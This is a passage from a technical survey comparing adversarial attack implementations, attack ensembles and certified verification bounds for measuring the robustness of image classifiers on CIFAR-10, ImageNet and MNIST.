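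Some of the differences between implementations of the same attack have known causes. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD averaged 90.9% with the original code and about 26% in ART. The ART version starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts use up queries at the first few perturbation budgets, so the search ends before it has tried smaller budgets. Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step when one would be enough.

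APGD scored 97.0% in ℓ∞ on ImageNet with AdvLib but 39.1% with the original code. The default loss may be part of the reason, since AdvLib uses the DLR loss and the original uses cross-entropy. But cross-entropy alone can't explain the drop, because the original code averaged 97.5% in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with the same loss.

Even the number of images processed together can affect an attack's result. In the main ℓ∞ runs, the TorchAttacks version of APGD stopped after a single forward pass. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it tied for first place with two other versions of APGD, at about 98.5%.

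The scores for those stopped runs also suggest that the benchmark may mishandle failed attacks. An attack that makes one forward pass and no backward pass can't succeed on any image that the model classifies correctly, so its score should be zero under the formula. The appendix lists scores between 56% and 66% on the five models. The cause is uncertain, but scores above 50% would result if the program drew a sloping line from the start of the attack's curve to zero accuracy, when the curve should stay flat. Such an error should hardly affect the leading attacks in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which succeed on almost every image. It could inflate the scores of attacks that often fail, such as VFGA on ImageNet, which succeeded on only 63.6% of the images.

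The original Brendel–Bethge program crashed unless every image in the batch had a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's FMN could fail in ℓ0. AttackBench saves the closest adversarial example seen during each attack, so its scores are based on an example that can be better than the one the library returns.

### Strength against speed

The strongest attack often doesn't offer the best trade-off between strength and speed. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scores 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD takes about three times as long, partly because it searches over budgets. In ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, VFGA uses about 400 queries to σ-zero's 2,000 and finishes in just over a third of the time, but scores 18 points lower.

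The largest reductions in queries and running time are on particular models. On the model from Wang and colleagues, the trust-region attack used 171 queries and scored 92.1% in ℓ∞, while APGDt scored 99.8% but used almost 1,600 queries and took 16 times as long. The faster attack may be enough for a first look at a model during training. But it scored only 64% on k-Winners-Take-All, so one would have to check it against a stronger attack before relying on it.

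Attacks that use the same number of queries can also differ in runtime. For ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, DDN and BIM both used about 2,000 queries, but BIM took almost four times as long. Query counts are a fair way to compare search methods, but runtimes also matter to anyone paying for computer time.

### Limits of a score based on a pool

The frontier is the best result of the attacks in the pool, so it is still an upper bound on the minimal distance. If every true minimum in the four-input example were half the frontier's distance, P and Q would still score 0.75.

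A weak pool of attacks also inflates the score of its strongest member. AttackBench had only six implementations for ℓ0, and σ-zero probably supplied most of the frontier used to score it at 98.4% and 99.8%. Scionis and colleagues built a frontier from more runs, including random restarts and targeted searches. On one CIFAR-10 model, a set of ℓ0 attacks scored 91.1% against that frontier with 4,000 queries, four-fifths of them used for σ-zero.

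Adding an attack can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a new attack finds a distance of 2 on the fourth input and does no better than P and Q on the rest. The frontier becomes 1, 2, 2 and 2, and the area is now cut off at 2. P's score rises from 0.75 to 1, and Q's falls from 0.75 to 0. P scores 1 even though its distances on the last two inputs are 3 and 6, because an attack doesn't have to match the frontier on the inputs where the frontier's distance is largest. With thousands of images the changes would usually be much smaller, but the cut-off still depends on the most robust image alone.

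The frontier for k-Winners-Take-All is probably well above the true distances. The repaired attack on this defence averaged over 2,000 points at a time. One such average would use up AttackBench's whole query limit, so no attack in the pool could have worked that way. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues used a pool with the same restriction, and they acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients.

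Default settings make the benchmark reproducible, but they may put attacks that benefit from tuning, such as FMN, at a disadvantage. Cinà and colleagues made an exception for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most versions run 10,000 steps by default for each of several penalty weights, so they reduced this to fit within 2,000 queries. The attack may find shorter distances with more queries than its benchmark scores show.

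Members of the AttackBench team also helped to create σ-zero, DDN, FMN, ALMA and the AdvLib library. The code is public, and attacks by other researchers lead in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, so there is no sign that the ranking favours the team's own work. Four of the 2026 paper's eight authors also worked on AttackBench, so the paper's use of the score isn't independent confirmation. Its scores also can't be compared with AttackBench's, because the 2026 frontier comes from seven attack algorithms, a set of 30 models that differs at least partly from AttackBench's, and a limit of 1,000 queries per run.

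## What is gained by combining attacks on each input?

Attacks with similar average distances often do best on different inputs, so an evaluator can run several and keep the closest adversarial example for each input. The distance to that example is still an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance, because the perturbation does fool the classifier. Adding another attack can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

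The combined robustness curve can lie below the curve of every attack in the pool. Suppose one attack finds distances of 1 and 3 on two inputs and another finds 3 and 1. At a budget of 2, each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy. Keeping the smaller distance for each input gives 1 and 1, so the combined accuracy is zero. If two attacks fool 50% and 40% of the inputs at some budget, together they fool between 50% and 90%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

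Taking the minimum also keeps errors that make a distance too small. If one program reports a distance of 0.01 for an altered image that the model still classifies correctly, that false distance replaces every correct one. An evaluator should therefore save each altered image, run the model on it again and measure the distance directly. If a model adds randomness to its predictions, an attack can also succeed by chance. When each of 60 attempts has a 5% chance of a lucky error, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time. For such models, Croce and Hein averaged the results over five runs and used, for each image, the attack that did best on average.

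### From median distances to AutoAttack

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, chose the best attack for each image when they compared six classifiers. One was their own "analysis by synthesis" model (ABS), which learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class that best explains the input. These are some of the median ℓ2 distances they found:

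| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| BIM with estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| DeepFool with estimated gradients | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Latent Descent | – | – | 2.7 |
| Nearest of all ℓ2 attacks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Mądry and colleagues' own evaluation of their adversarially trained network had given a median above 5. The Boundary Attack alone lowered it to 1.4, and adding the other attacks didn't lower it further. On ABS, the combined median was slightly below that of any single attack, and accuracy at a budget of 1.5 fell from 83% under the best single attack to 80% under the combination. Schott and colleagues had designed Latent Descent for ABS, yet DeepFool had a lower median. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial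 Attacks* (2019) also reports a worst-case median, based on the closest adversarial example found for each sample.

AutoAttack also combines attacks on each input, but only at one perturbation budget. FAB, one of its four attacks, searches for a minimal distance, but AutoAttack only checks whether the distance FAB finds is within the budget.

For most models, combining attacks adds very little to the best single attack. On 31 of the 46 deterministic models listed by Croce and Hein, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, was at most 0.1 percentage points lower than under the best of the four. On seven models, the difference was more than 0.5 points. The largest difference, 2.2 points, was on a CIFAR-10 model from Wang and Zhang, where APGD with the DLR loss left 29.7% accuracy, FAB left 29.1% and all four attacks together left 26.9%. Attacks with almost the same success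 rate can therefore succeed on partly different images.

The larger benefit of combining attacks is protection against choosing the wrong one. On the model where it did worst, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. The largest gaps were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for APGD with the DLR loss.

Two of the attacks in AutoAttack are themselves combinations, because each targets nine wrong classes in turn. One of them, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, reduced accuracy more than five random restarts of the untargeted version did in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a difference of up to 12.5 points.

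### Which attacks add the most

Marro and Lombardi tested combinations of their seven attacks on small networks where they knew the exact distances. For each pool size, they picked the combination whose distances had the highest average R² with the exact ones, provided that it fooled the network on every image. With their strong settings, each step up to five attacks added one attack to the previous pool:

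| Attacks in pool | Added on MNIST | Overestimate | R² | Added on CIFAR-10 | Overestimate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | DeepFool | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| 2 | Carlini–Wagner | 8.0% | 0.986 | PGD | 4.7% | 0.995 |
| 3 | Brendel–Bethge | 4.7% | 0.989 | Carlini–Wagner | 2.5% | 0.996 |
| 4 | DeepFool | 4.4% | 0.991 | Brendel–Bethge | 2.2% | 0.997 |
| 5 | BIM | 4.1% | 0.992 | BIM | 2.2% | 0.997 |
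| 7 | Fast gradient, noise | 4.1% | 0.992 | Fast gradient, noise | 2.2% | 0.997 |

Three well-chosen attacks get most of the benefit, but the best three differ between the datasets. Marro and Lombardi highlight the combination of BIM, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner. With the strong settings, the R² between its distances and the exact ones was 0.988 on MNIST but only 0.935 on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool alone reached 0.989. With the faster, balanced settings, it was 0.986 on MNIST and 0.993 on CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number, at least for how consistently the pool tracks the exact distance.

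Adding a third attack on MNIST improved R² by only 0.003 but cut the overestimate from 8.0% to 4.7%. The overestimate is therefore a more useful measure than R² for someone who wants to use the distances without correcting them.

An attack's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to a pool. Removing a single attack from the full pool changed the overestimate as follows:

| Attack removed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
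|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| BIM | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepFool | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 6.8% | 2.5% |

On MNIST, BIM and PGD were the two most accurate attacks, yet removing either one hardly mattered because the other searches in nearly the same way. Removing Brendel–Bethge did the most harm, although its distances were 18.5% too long on average. On CIFAR-10 its distances were 509% too long, yet removing it still made the combined results slightly worse. Combining attacks keeps only the smallest distance found for each image, so an attack that usually does badly can still help if it is the best one on some images.

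Marro and Lombardi chose and scored the pools on the same images, but with more than 2,000 images per dataset, luck in the choice of images probably had little effect. The choice of networks matters more, since the best first attack on MNIST was not the best on CIFAR-10.

### Shared blind spots

How much a second attack helps depends on how often it succeeds where the first one fails. Suppose two attacks each miss the nearest adversarial example on 20% of the inputs. If their misses are independent, both miss on only 4%. If they always miss on the same inputs, the pair still misses on 20%.

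All the attacks in a pool can miss the same error. In the one-input network, every attack that starts at x = 0 and follows the gradient misses the nearer error at −1.2, so adding more of them doesn't help. An attack that starts at −0.5 would find it.

Gradient masking can weaken every gradient-based attack at once. On a CIFAR-10 defence from Xiao and colleagues, FAB fooled the model on none of the inputs it had classified correctly, and the better of the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. Square Attack was also the best or joint best of AutoAttack's members on all nine MNIST models. A pool of only gradient-based attacks would have missed many of the errors Square Attack found, however many restarts it used.

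### Spending a fixed number of queries

Running every attack in full takes a lot of computation, so a practical ensemble has to divide its queries among them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, which builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack and step count that give the greatest improvement per added step. Its two ensembles did at least as well as existing ones on 44 of 45 leading RobustBench defences, and better than the best known result on 29. AutoAE optimises accuracy at a single perturbation budget.

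Scionis and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to whole robustness curves. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm algorithms: σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD, PDGD, ALMA, DDN and a new version of APGD. Each algorithm gets one ordinary run, nine targeted runs and, if it supports random starting points, five runs from those, with up to 1,000 queries per run. For ℓ∞, the pool consists of FMN, PDPGD and the new APGD, which is run with each of two losses. This makes 60 runs and up to 60,000 queries per image.

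They divided their 30 models into 17 for building the ensembles and 13 held-out models for testing them. The construction is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning ahead:

1. Start with no queries assigned to any run.
2. Consider every way of raising one run's allowance to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. For each, calculate how much the ensemble's average AOI on the 17 models would rise, and divide by the number of added queries.
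4. Make the change with the greatest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total budget runs out or no change helps.

For example, if 100 more queries for one run would raise the AOI by 0.5 points and a new run of 400 queries would raise it by 1.2, the procedure picks the first, because it gains 0.005 points per query instead of 0.003. The procedure can give queries to a random restart only if it is also using the ordinary run of the same attack, and it can't give a less likely target class more queries than a more likely one.

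The gain from a given run never increases as the ensemble grows, because a run helps on an input only by the amount it reduces the smallest distance found so far. This makes it reasonable to build the ensemble greedily, adding the run with the largest gain per query at each step, but this may not find the best ensemble. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the greedy method would first choose a 100-query run that gains 1 point, leaving too few queries for a 1,000-query run that gains 5.

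Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Since the procedure never takes queries away from a run, each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, and an evaluator can extend an evaluation without starting again. At 12,000 queries, the division was:

| Norm | Queries by algorithm | Of which restarts | Of which targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
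| ℓ1 | APGD 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGD 2,900 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 | 8,700 | 100 |

Most of the queries repeat the same few algorithms from other starting points or towards other classes. DDN, which tied for first place in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, gets no queries, while ALMA, which was not among the top five there, gets a quarter of the ℓ2 budget. The two studies used different models, but this is consistent with the results on small networks, where the best single attacks were not always the most useful in a pool.

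The nested ensembles also let an evaluator decide early between two models. Suppose one model has been tested with 12,000 queries and a new candidate with 4,000. If the candidate's curve is already lower everywhere, its remaining 8,000 queries cannot raise it, so Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the candidate. This comparison shows which model would do better at 12,000 queries each, but not which is more robust, since a stronger attack might lower the first model's curve by more.

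### APGD as a minimum-norm attack

Croce and Hein's original APGD searches within a fixed budget. Its first steps are twice as long as the budget, so it explores widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then continues from the best point found so far. To get a distance from this attack, AttackBench had to run it at about ten budgets for each image.

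The new version, APGD_min, finds a distance in one run by changing the budget as it goes. It makes a first guess with the linear formula, using the gradient at the current point in place of the weights. It then lowers or raises the budget as FMN does, depending on whether the current point is adversarial. The adjustments shrink during the run, and the step size changes in proportion to the budget. At a checkpoint, the attack can halve its step size and return to the closest adversarial example it has found.

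APGD_min receives 75% of the queries in the ℓ1 ensemble and 62.5% in the ℓ∞ ensemble. This suggests it was useful on the training models, but the experiments don't include ensembles rebuilt without it, which would isolate its contribution.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The AOI columns give averages over the models:

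| Norm | AutoAttack's AOI | Ensemble's AOI, 4,000 queries | Ensemble's AOI, 12,000 queries | Models on which the larger ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 |

Counting the models on which the ensemble wins makes its advantage look larger than it is. In ℓ1, the margins at 12,000 queries range from zero to 2.1 points. In ℓ∞, the ensemble never leads by more than one point, and it loses on three models by less than 0.2 points each. The margins are largest in ℓ2, where the ensemble leads by up to 4.8 points, on an ImageNet model from Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues, and loses only once, by 0.04 points.

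The study has no AutoAttack result for comparison in ℓ0. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models. With 4,000 queries, its lowest score was 92.5%, on a model that Zhong and colleagues trained against ℓ0 perturbations. Only three algorithms in the pool support ℓ0, so the frontier used to calculate these scores comes from less varied attacks than the ℓ2 frontier.

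The ensembles transferred well to new models. For every norm and query limit, the average AOI on the held-out models was within 0.4 points of the average on the training models. But all 30 models are robust and come from similar sources, so this is weak evidence of how the ensembles would do against an unusual defence.

Robust accuracy at the usual reference budgets gives a less favourable picture. With 12,000 queries per image:

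- In ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered the measured accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. On the model from Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues, accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.
- In ℓ1, it matched or beat AutoAttack on ten models, and the average improvement was 0.6 points.
- In ℓ∞, it beat AutoAttack on one model, by two images in 1,000, tied on four and lost on eight. AutoAttack's measured accuracy was 0.2 points lower on average.

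AutoAttack can also need far fewer queries at a single perturbation budget. On the held-out models, it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image, with the lowest counts on the most fragile models. These results give no reason to replace it for an ℓ∞ leaderboard at one budget. The ensemble is more attractive for measuring the whole curve, because AutoAttack has to run again at each new budget.

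### How fair is the comparison?

AutoAttack's curve joins its accuracies at ten budgets with straight lines. Nine of the budgets are percentiles of the frontier's distances. Where the real curve falls below these lines, as it often does in a long tail of robust inputs, the lines add area under the curve and lower AutoAttack's score.

A small example shows that the error could matter. Suppose a model classifies every unaltered input correctly, the frontier's mean distance is 1 and its largest is 4, and the most robust tenth of the inputs have distances between 2 and 4, with an average of 2.5. The area under the real curve beyond a budget of 2 is 0.05, but the area under a straight line from 10% accuracy at 2 to zero at 4 is 0.1. An attack that matched the frontier on every input would then score 2.95/3, or 98.3%, instead of 100%. That loss of 1.7 points is larger than the ensemble's average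 lead in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Where the real curve lies above the line, the error instead raises AutoAttack's score.

The accuracies at the reference budgets involve no interpolation, so they are a partial check. They confirm the ensemble's lead in ℓ2 and support a small one in ℓ1. In ℓ∞ the lead disappears, even on the three ImageNet models where the ensemble's AOI was about 0.8 to 1 point higher. The ensemble might still be better at other budgets, but a difference of 0.3 points in average AOI is too small to show it.

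The ensembles' scores may also be biased because the ensembles come from the same pool that defines the frontier. Their runs are shortened versions of the runs that set the frontier's distances, so their scores must approach 100% as they receive more queries. In ℓ∞, a score of 99.6% means that 12,000 queries find almost everything that up to 60,000 would, but the distances could still be far from the true minimum.

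The frontier affects which of the two methods scores higher on a given model only through the budget at which the area is cut off. The AOI formula subtracts each method's area from the same number and divides both results by the same number, so the method with the smaller area always scores higher.

The frontier doesn't appear to include AutoAttack's results, since the pool lists neither AutoAttack nor two of its members, FAB and Square Attack. On one ImageNet model in ℓ∞, AutoAttack left 32.2% accuracy and the 12,000-query ensemble left 33.1%, so AutoAttack fooled the model within the budget on at least nine images where the ensemble did not. Other runs in the pool may have found those errors. If they didn't, the frontier is too high on those images and the ensemble's score is slightly inflated.

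Scionis and colleagues note that their pool could include gradient-free attacks, since the method needs only a distance for each input. It could also include AutoAttack's results, because the norm of each adversarial perturbation AutoAttack finds is within the budget and is an upper bound on the input's minimal distance. An evaluator who has run both methods can take the smaller distance for each image, and the combined accuracy at the reference budget will then be no higher than the lower of the two methods' accuracies.

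## What does the gap between certified bounds and attack distances mean?

Combining attacks lowers the upper bound on the minimal distance, and proofs raise the lower bound. The gap between the two can be wide. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, Weng and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, while their attack distances averaged 0.022, about 16 times as much. The attack might have missed much closer adversarial examples, the proof might have been weak, or both.

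### Interval arithmetic

Certified lower bounds on larger networks usually come from incomplete verifiers, which compute a value that the correct class's lead can't fall below anywhere within a given radius. If that value is positive, the radius is safe. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because either the network is vulnerable or the estimate is too low.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get such a value. The one-input network has the score

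s(x) = 1.1 − 0.5 · ReLU(x + 0.2) − 1.1 · ReLU(−x − 0.2),

and its input is x = 0. Within a radius r of at least 0.2, the first ReLU outputs at most r + 0.2 and the second at most r − 0.2. The score is therefore at least

1.1 − 0.5(r + 0.2) − 1.1(r − 0.2) = 1.22 − 1.6r,

which stays positive until r = 0.7625. Interval arithmetic thus certifies 0.7625, while the exact distance is 1.2 and the attack that follows the gradient finds 2.0. The proof falls short because it lets both units peak at once, which no single input can do.

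### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The straight line u(z − l)/(u − l) meets the ReLU at both ends of this range and lies above it in between. Any line αz with a slope α from 0 to 1 lies on or below the ReLU. Three well-known methods share the upper line but differ below it:

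- Fast-Lin, from Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.
- CROWN, on which the verifier α,β-CROWN builds, picks the slope for each unit that keeps the line close to the ReLU. The area between them is smallest with a slope of 1 if u is larger than −l, and 0 if it is smaller.
- The triangle relaxation requires the output to be at least 0 and at least z. With the upper line, these limits form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. Using both lower limits together requires a linear program.

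Fast-Lin and CROWN need no solver. They work backwards from the score through the layers, replacing each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is negative and its lower line if it is positive. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the score within the radius. The function's minimum there is its value at the original image minus the radius times the dual norm of its weights. They first need l and u for every hidden unit, which they find by applying the same procedure layer by layer.

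For the one-input network with r = 1, the upper lines are 0.6(x + 1) for the first ReLU and 0.4(1 − x) for the second. The score is then at least

1.1 − 0.5 · 0.6(x + 1) − 1.1 · 0.4(1 − x) = 0.36 + 0.14x.

Between −1 and 1, this is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 0.22. The true lowest score is also 0.22, while interval arithmetic gives −0.38.

A binary search then finds the largest radius that the method can prove safe. The proof succeeds at 1, fails at 1.5 and 1.25, and succeeds at 1.125, and the search eventually converges to 1.2. Each step recomputes l and u for the new radius, because wide ranges give loose lines. That is why the mixed-integer solver's first lower bound on this network, calculated for inputs from −2 to 2, was useless.

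When there are several wrong classes, the verifier repeats the search for each one and keeps the smallest radius. Weng and colleagues get a tighter bound by bounding the difference between the two logits directly. Bounding each logit separately is looser because the correct logit may reach its minimum at a different input from the one where the wrong logit reaches its maximum.

### Why the bounds are usually loose

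All three relaxations give exactly 1.2 on the one-input network because the network is unusual in two ways. Both ReLUs lower the score, so only the upper lines matter. The network also has only one input, so both upper lines touch their ReLUs at the same two points, x = −r and x = r, and the lowest value always falls on one of them. An image has hundreds of pixels, and each unit reaches its extremes at a different combination of pixel values, so many of the lines lie well above their ReLUs at the input where the bound is lowest.

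Even with one input, the relaxation can certify far too small a radius if the units have opposite effects. Suppose the score is 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with two separate units computing the same thing. The score always equals 1, so no adversarial example exists. But the triangle relaxation treats the units separately. At x = 0 it allows the first to output 0 and the second r/2, so it certifies a radius of only 2. Fast-Lin also certifies 2, but using a lower line with a slope of 0 or 1 would certify only 1. Later versions of CROWN therefore adjust the slopes to improve the bound.

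In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues trace the looseness to three causes. The relaxation ignores some of the connections between units in the same layer, it loses some precision at every unstable unit, and loose ranges in early layers make the ranges in later layers looser.

Salman and colleagues also prove that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation. This limit also applies to methods that work with the dual problem, a maximisation in which every feasible value is a valid lower bound. To measure its effect, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly for every hidden unit, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The resulting bounds were only slightly better than those of a fast method, so more computation of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

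### How wide the gaps are

Weng and colleagues compared certified radii with attack distances on 100 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. These are the average ℓ∞ distances:

| Network | Best certified radius | Exact distance | Attack distance | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.5 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.3 |
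| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0339 | – | 0.129 | 3.8 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0243 | – | 0.148 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | – | 0.130 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | – | 0.0235 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | – | 0.0187 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | – | 0.0218 | 16 |

The attack was Carlini–Wagner. On the last four networks, linear programming was too slow, so the certified radii come from Fast-Lin alone.

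Tjeng and colleagues also found that the best certified ℓ∞ radius was less than half the exact distance on small MNIST networks, and that the gap was wider on the deeper network. They used the same two networks with 20 units per layer, so their result confirms the exact distances but adds no new cases. The gap also depends on the norm. In ℓ2, the attack distance on the smaller network was only 1.3 times the best certified radius.

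Salman and colleagues measured ℓ∞ gaps on other networks, using PGD for the upper bound. On MNIST, PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks with standard or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times the radii for networks trained to minimise a provable bound. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times the radii for every kind of training. These figures are medians over ten images, so they are rough.

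The CIFAR-10 gaps of 14 to 21 in the table are far wider. Better bounds can't explain much of the difference, since the fast method that Salman and colleagues tested works much like Fast-Lin and did nearly as well as the tightest relaxation. Differences between the networks probably explain more of it.

### Which end is loose?

On the small networks where the exact distance is known, most of the gap came from loose certified bounds. With two layers, the attack overshot the exact distance by 4%, while the certified radius was 59% too short. With three layers, the figures were 19% and 64%.

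Salman and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact column comes from the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which ran for up to an hour on each problem. When the solver ran out of time on some images, the true accuracy lies in the range shown.

| Training | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Exact accuracy | Certified, triangle | Certified, fast method |
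|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3–79.6% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6–83.8% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Provable bound | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| Provable bound | 0.3 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 33.2% |

On the adversarially trained network, the solver raised certified accuracy by 27 points but lowered the accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points. The original certified accuracy was therefore at least 27 points below the true robust accuracy. The accuracy under attack could still be up to 18 points too high, because the solver left 18% of the images undecided.

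The bottom row shows the opposite, with the attack giving the looser bound. At a budget of 0.3, the triangle relaxation was 0.3 points too low and PGD was 2.6 points too high. Training had made the network easy to bound but not easier to attack. Both bounds were loose on the convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues tested at a budget of 0.4. PGD overstated the network's accuracy by almost ten points, and the 37.5% certified by an earlier fast verifier was 13.5 points too low.

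### Does this carry over to larger networks?

Exact distances aren't available for large networks, so the evidence is indirect. The effect of depth is the first reason to think the certified radius is still a looser bound on the true distance than the attack distance is. As the MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer grew from two layers to four, the attack distance stayed between 0.129 and 0.148, while the certified radius fell to about a quarter of its two-layer value. The relaxation is expected to get looser with each layer, so the certified radius can fall even if the true distance doesn't.

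A wide gap is probably due mostly to a loose certified bound, but a narrow one could come from either the bound or the attack. If the attack distance is 16 times the certified radius, the two are equally far from the true minimal distance, as ratios, only if the attack distance is four times the true one. On undefended networks, that error would be far larger than the average error of any attack compared with exact ℓ∞ distances, except random noise and the badly tuned Brendel–Bethge attack. If the attack distance is only 1.5 times the certified radius, an overshoot of 22% would be enough, and good attacks sometimes overshoot by that much.

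Results from small networks may not hold for deeper ones, because attacks may also get worse with depth. On the networks with 20 units per layer, adding a layer shortened the exact distance by 12%, but the attack distance rose slightly. A steady attack distance on deeper networks could hide a similar drop in the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi also measured their low overestimates on shallow networks, and PGD did worse on networks trained for larger budgets.

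For a large network with standard or adversarial training and no sign of gradient masking, the attack distance is probably a better estimate of the true minimal distance than the certified bound is, but no experiment shows how large its error might be. If there are signs of masking, even this weak preference for the attack distance is unjustified.

Two models can sometimes be compared despite wide gaps. Weng and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.173 on an adversarially trained MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units. This exceeds the average attack distance of 0.148 on the undefended version, so if the two sets of images are comparable, adversarial training must have increased the average minimal distance. With four layers, the certified radius was 0.112 and the undefended attack distance was 0.130, so the ranges overlap and the same conclusion can't be proved.

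### Newer verifiers and certified training

Branch and bound can improve the attack as well as tighten the relaxation. The verifier used in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) first runs ten steps of PGD, then repeatedly runs a 500-step attack as it works through the branches, which supply new points to test. It stops each query after 60 or 300 seconds.

Another approach is to improve the relaxation itself. Semidefinite relaxations are convex relaxations that take more computation but can account for interactions between units in the same layer, so the triangle limit doesn't apply to them. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) develops a faster method of this kind. Without branching, the method certified more images on the paper's benchmarks than strong verifiers that branch, including β-CROWN with 150 seconds per image.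 This suggests that much of the remaining gap on those models came from weak bounds, which fits the view that certified bounds are often further from the true minimal distance than attack distances are.

Verifiers have made less progress on larger budgets. *FocusBranch* (2026), which applies branch and bound to ℓ0, verified 99.8% of the candidate cases when up to three pixels could change, but 87.8% over all its tests, which went up to six pixels. In ℓ∞, *E-Globe* (2026) found that the gap between the bounds from linear relaxation and the true lowest score grew substantially as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1. The same happens in the one-input network. Interval arithmetic is exact up to a radius of 0.2, within which neither unit can switch, but its bound on the lowest score is 0.33 too low at a radius of 0.5 and 0.6 too low at 1.

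*E-Globe* also reports that PGD's estimates of the lowest score were often more than 0.2 too high on CIFAR-10. This overestimate affects robustness measurements less than its size suggests, because an attack needs only a score below zero to prove that an error exists. But when an attack fails, PGD's final score is a poor measure of how close it came to succeeding.

Certified training reduces the gap by changing the network, because minimising a provable bound leads to weights for which that bound is tight. This works even with the very loose bounds of interval arithmetic. Salman and colleagues point to earlier work in which careful training with these bounds gave the best verified accuracy of its time. However, certified training can greatly reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. Salman and colleagues' network trained for a budget of 0.3 misclassified 39% of MNIST digits without any attack.

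Recent papers on certified training report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same model. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy for seven-layer convolutional networks, at budgets that include 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy unless one of the programs has a mistake, because no attack can fool the network on an image with a valid proof. The gap between them is the share of images that are neither proved safe nor successfully attacked.

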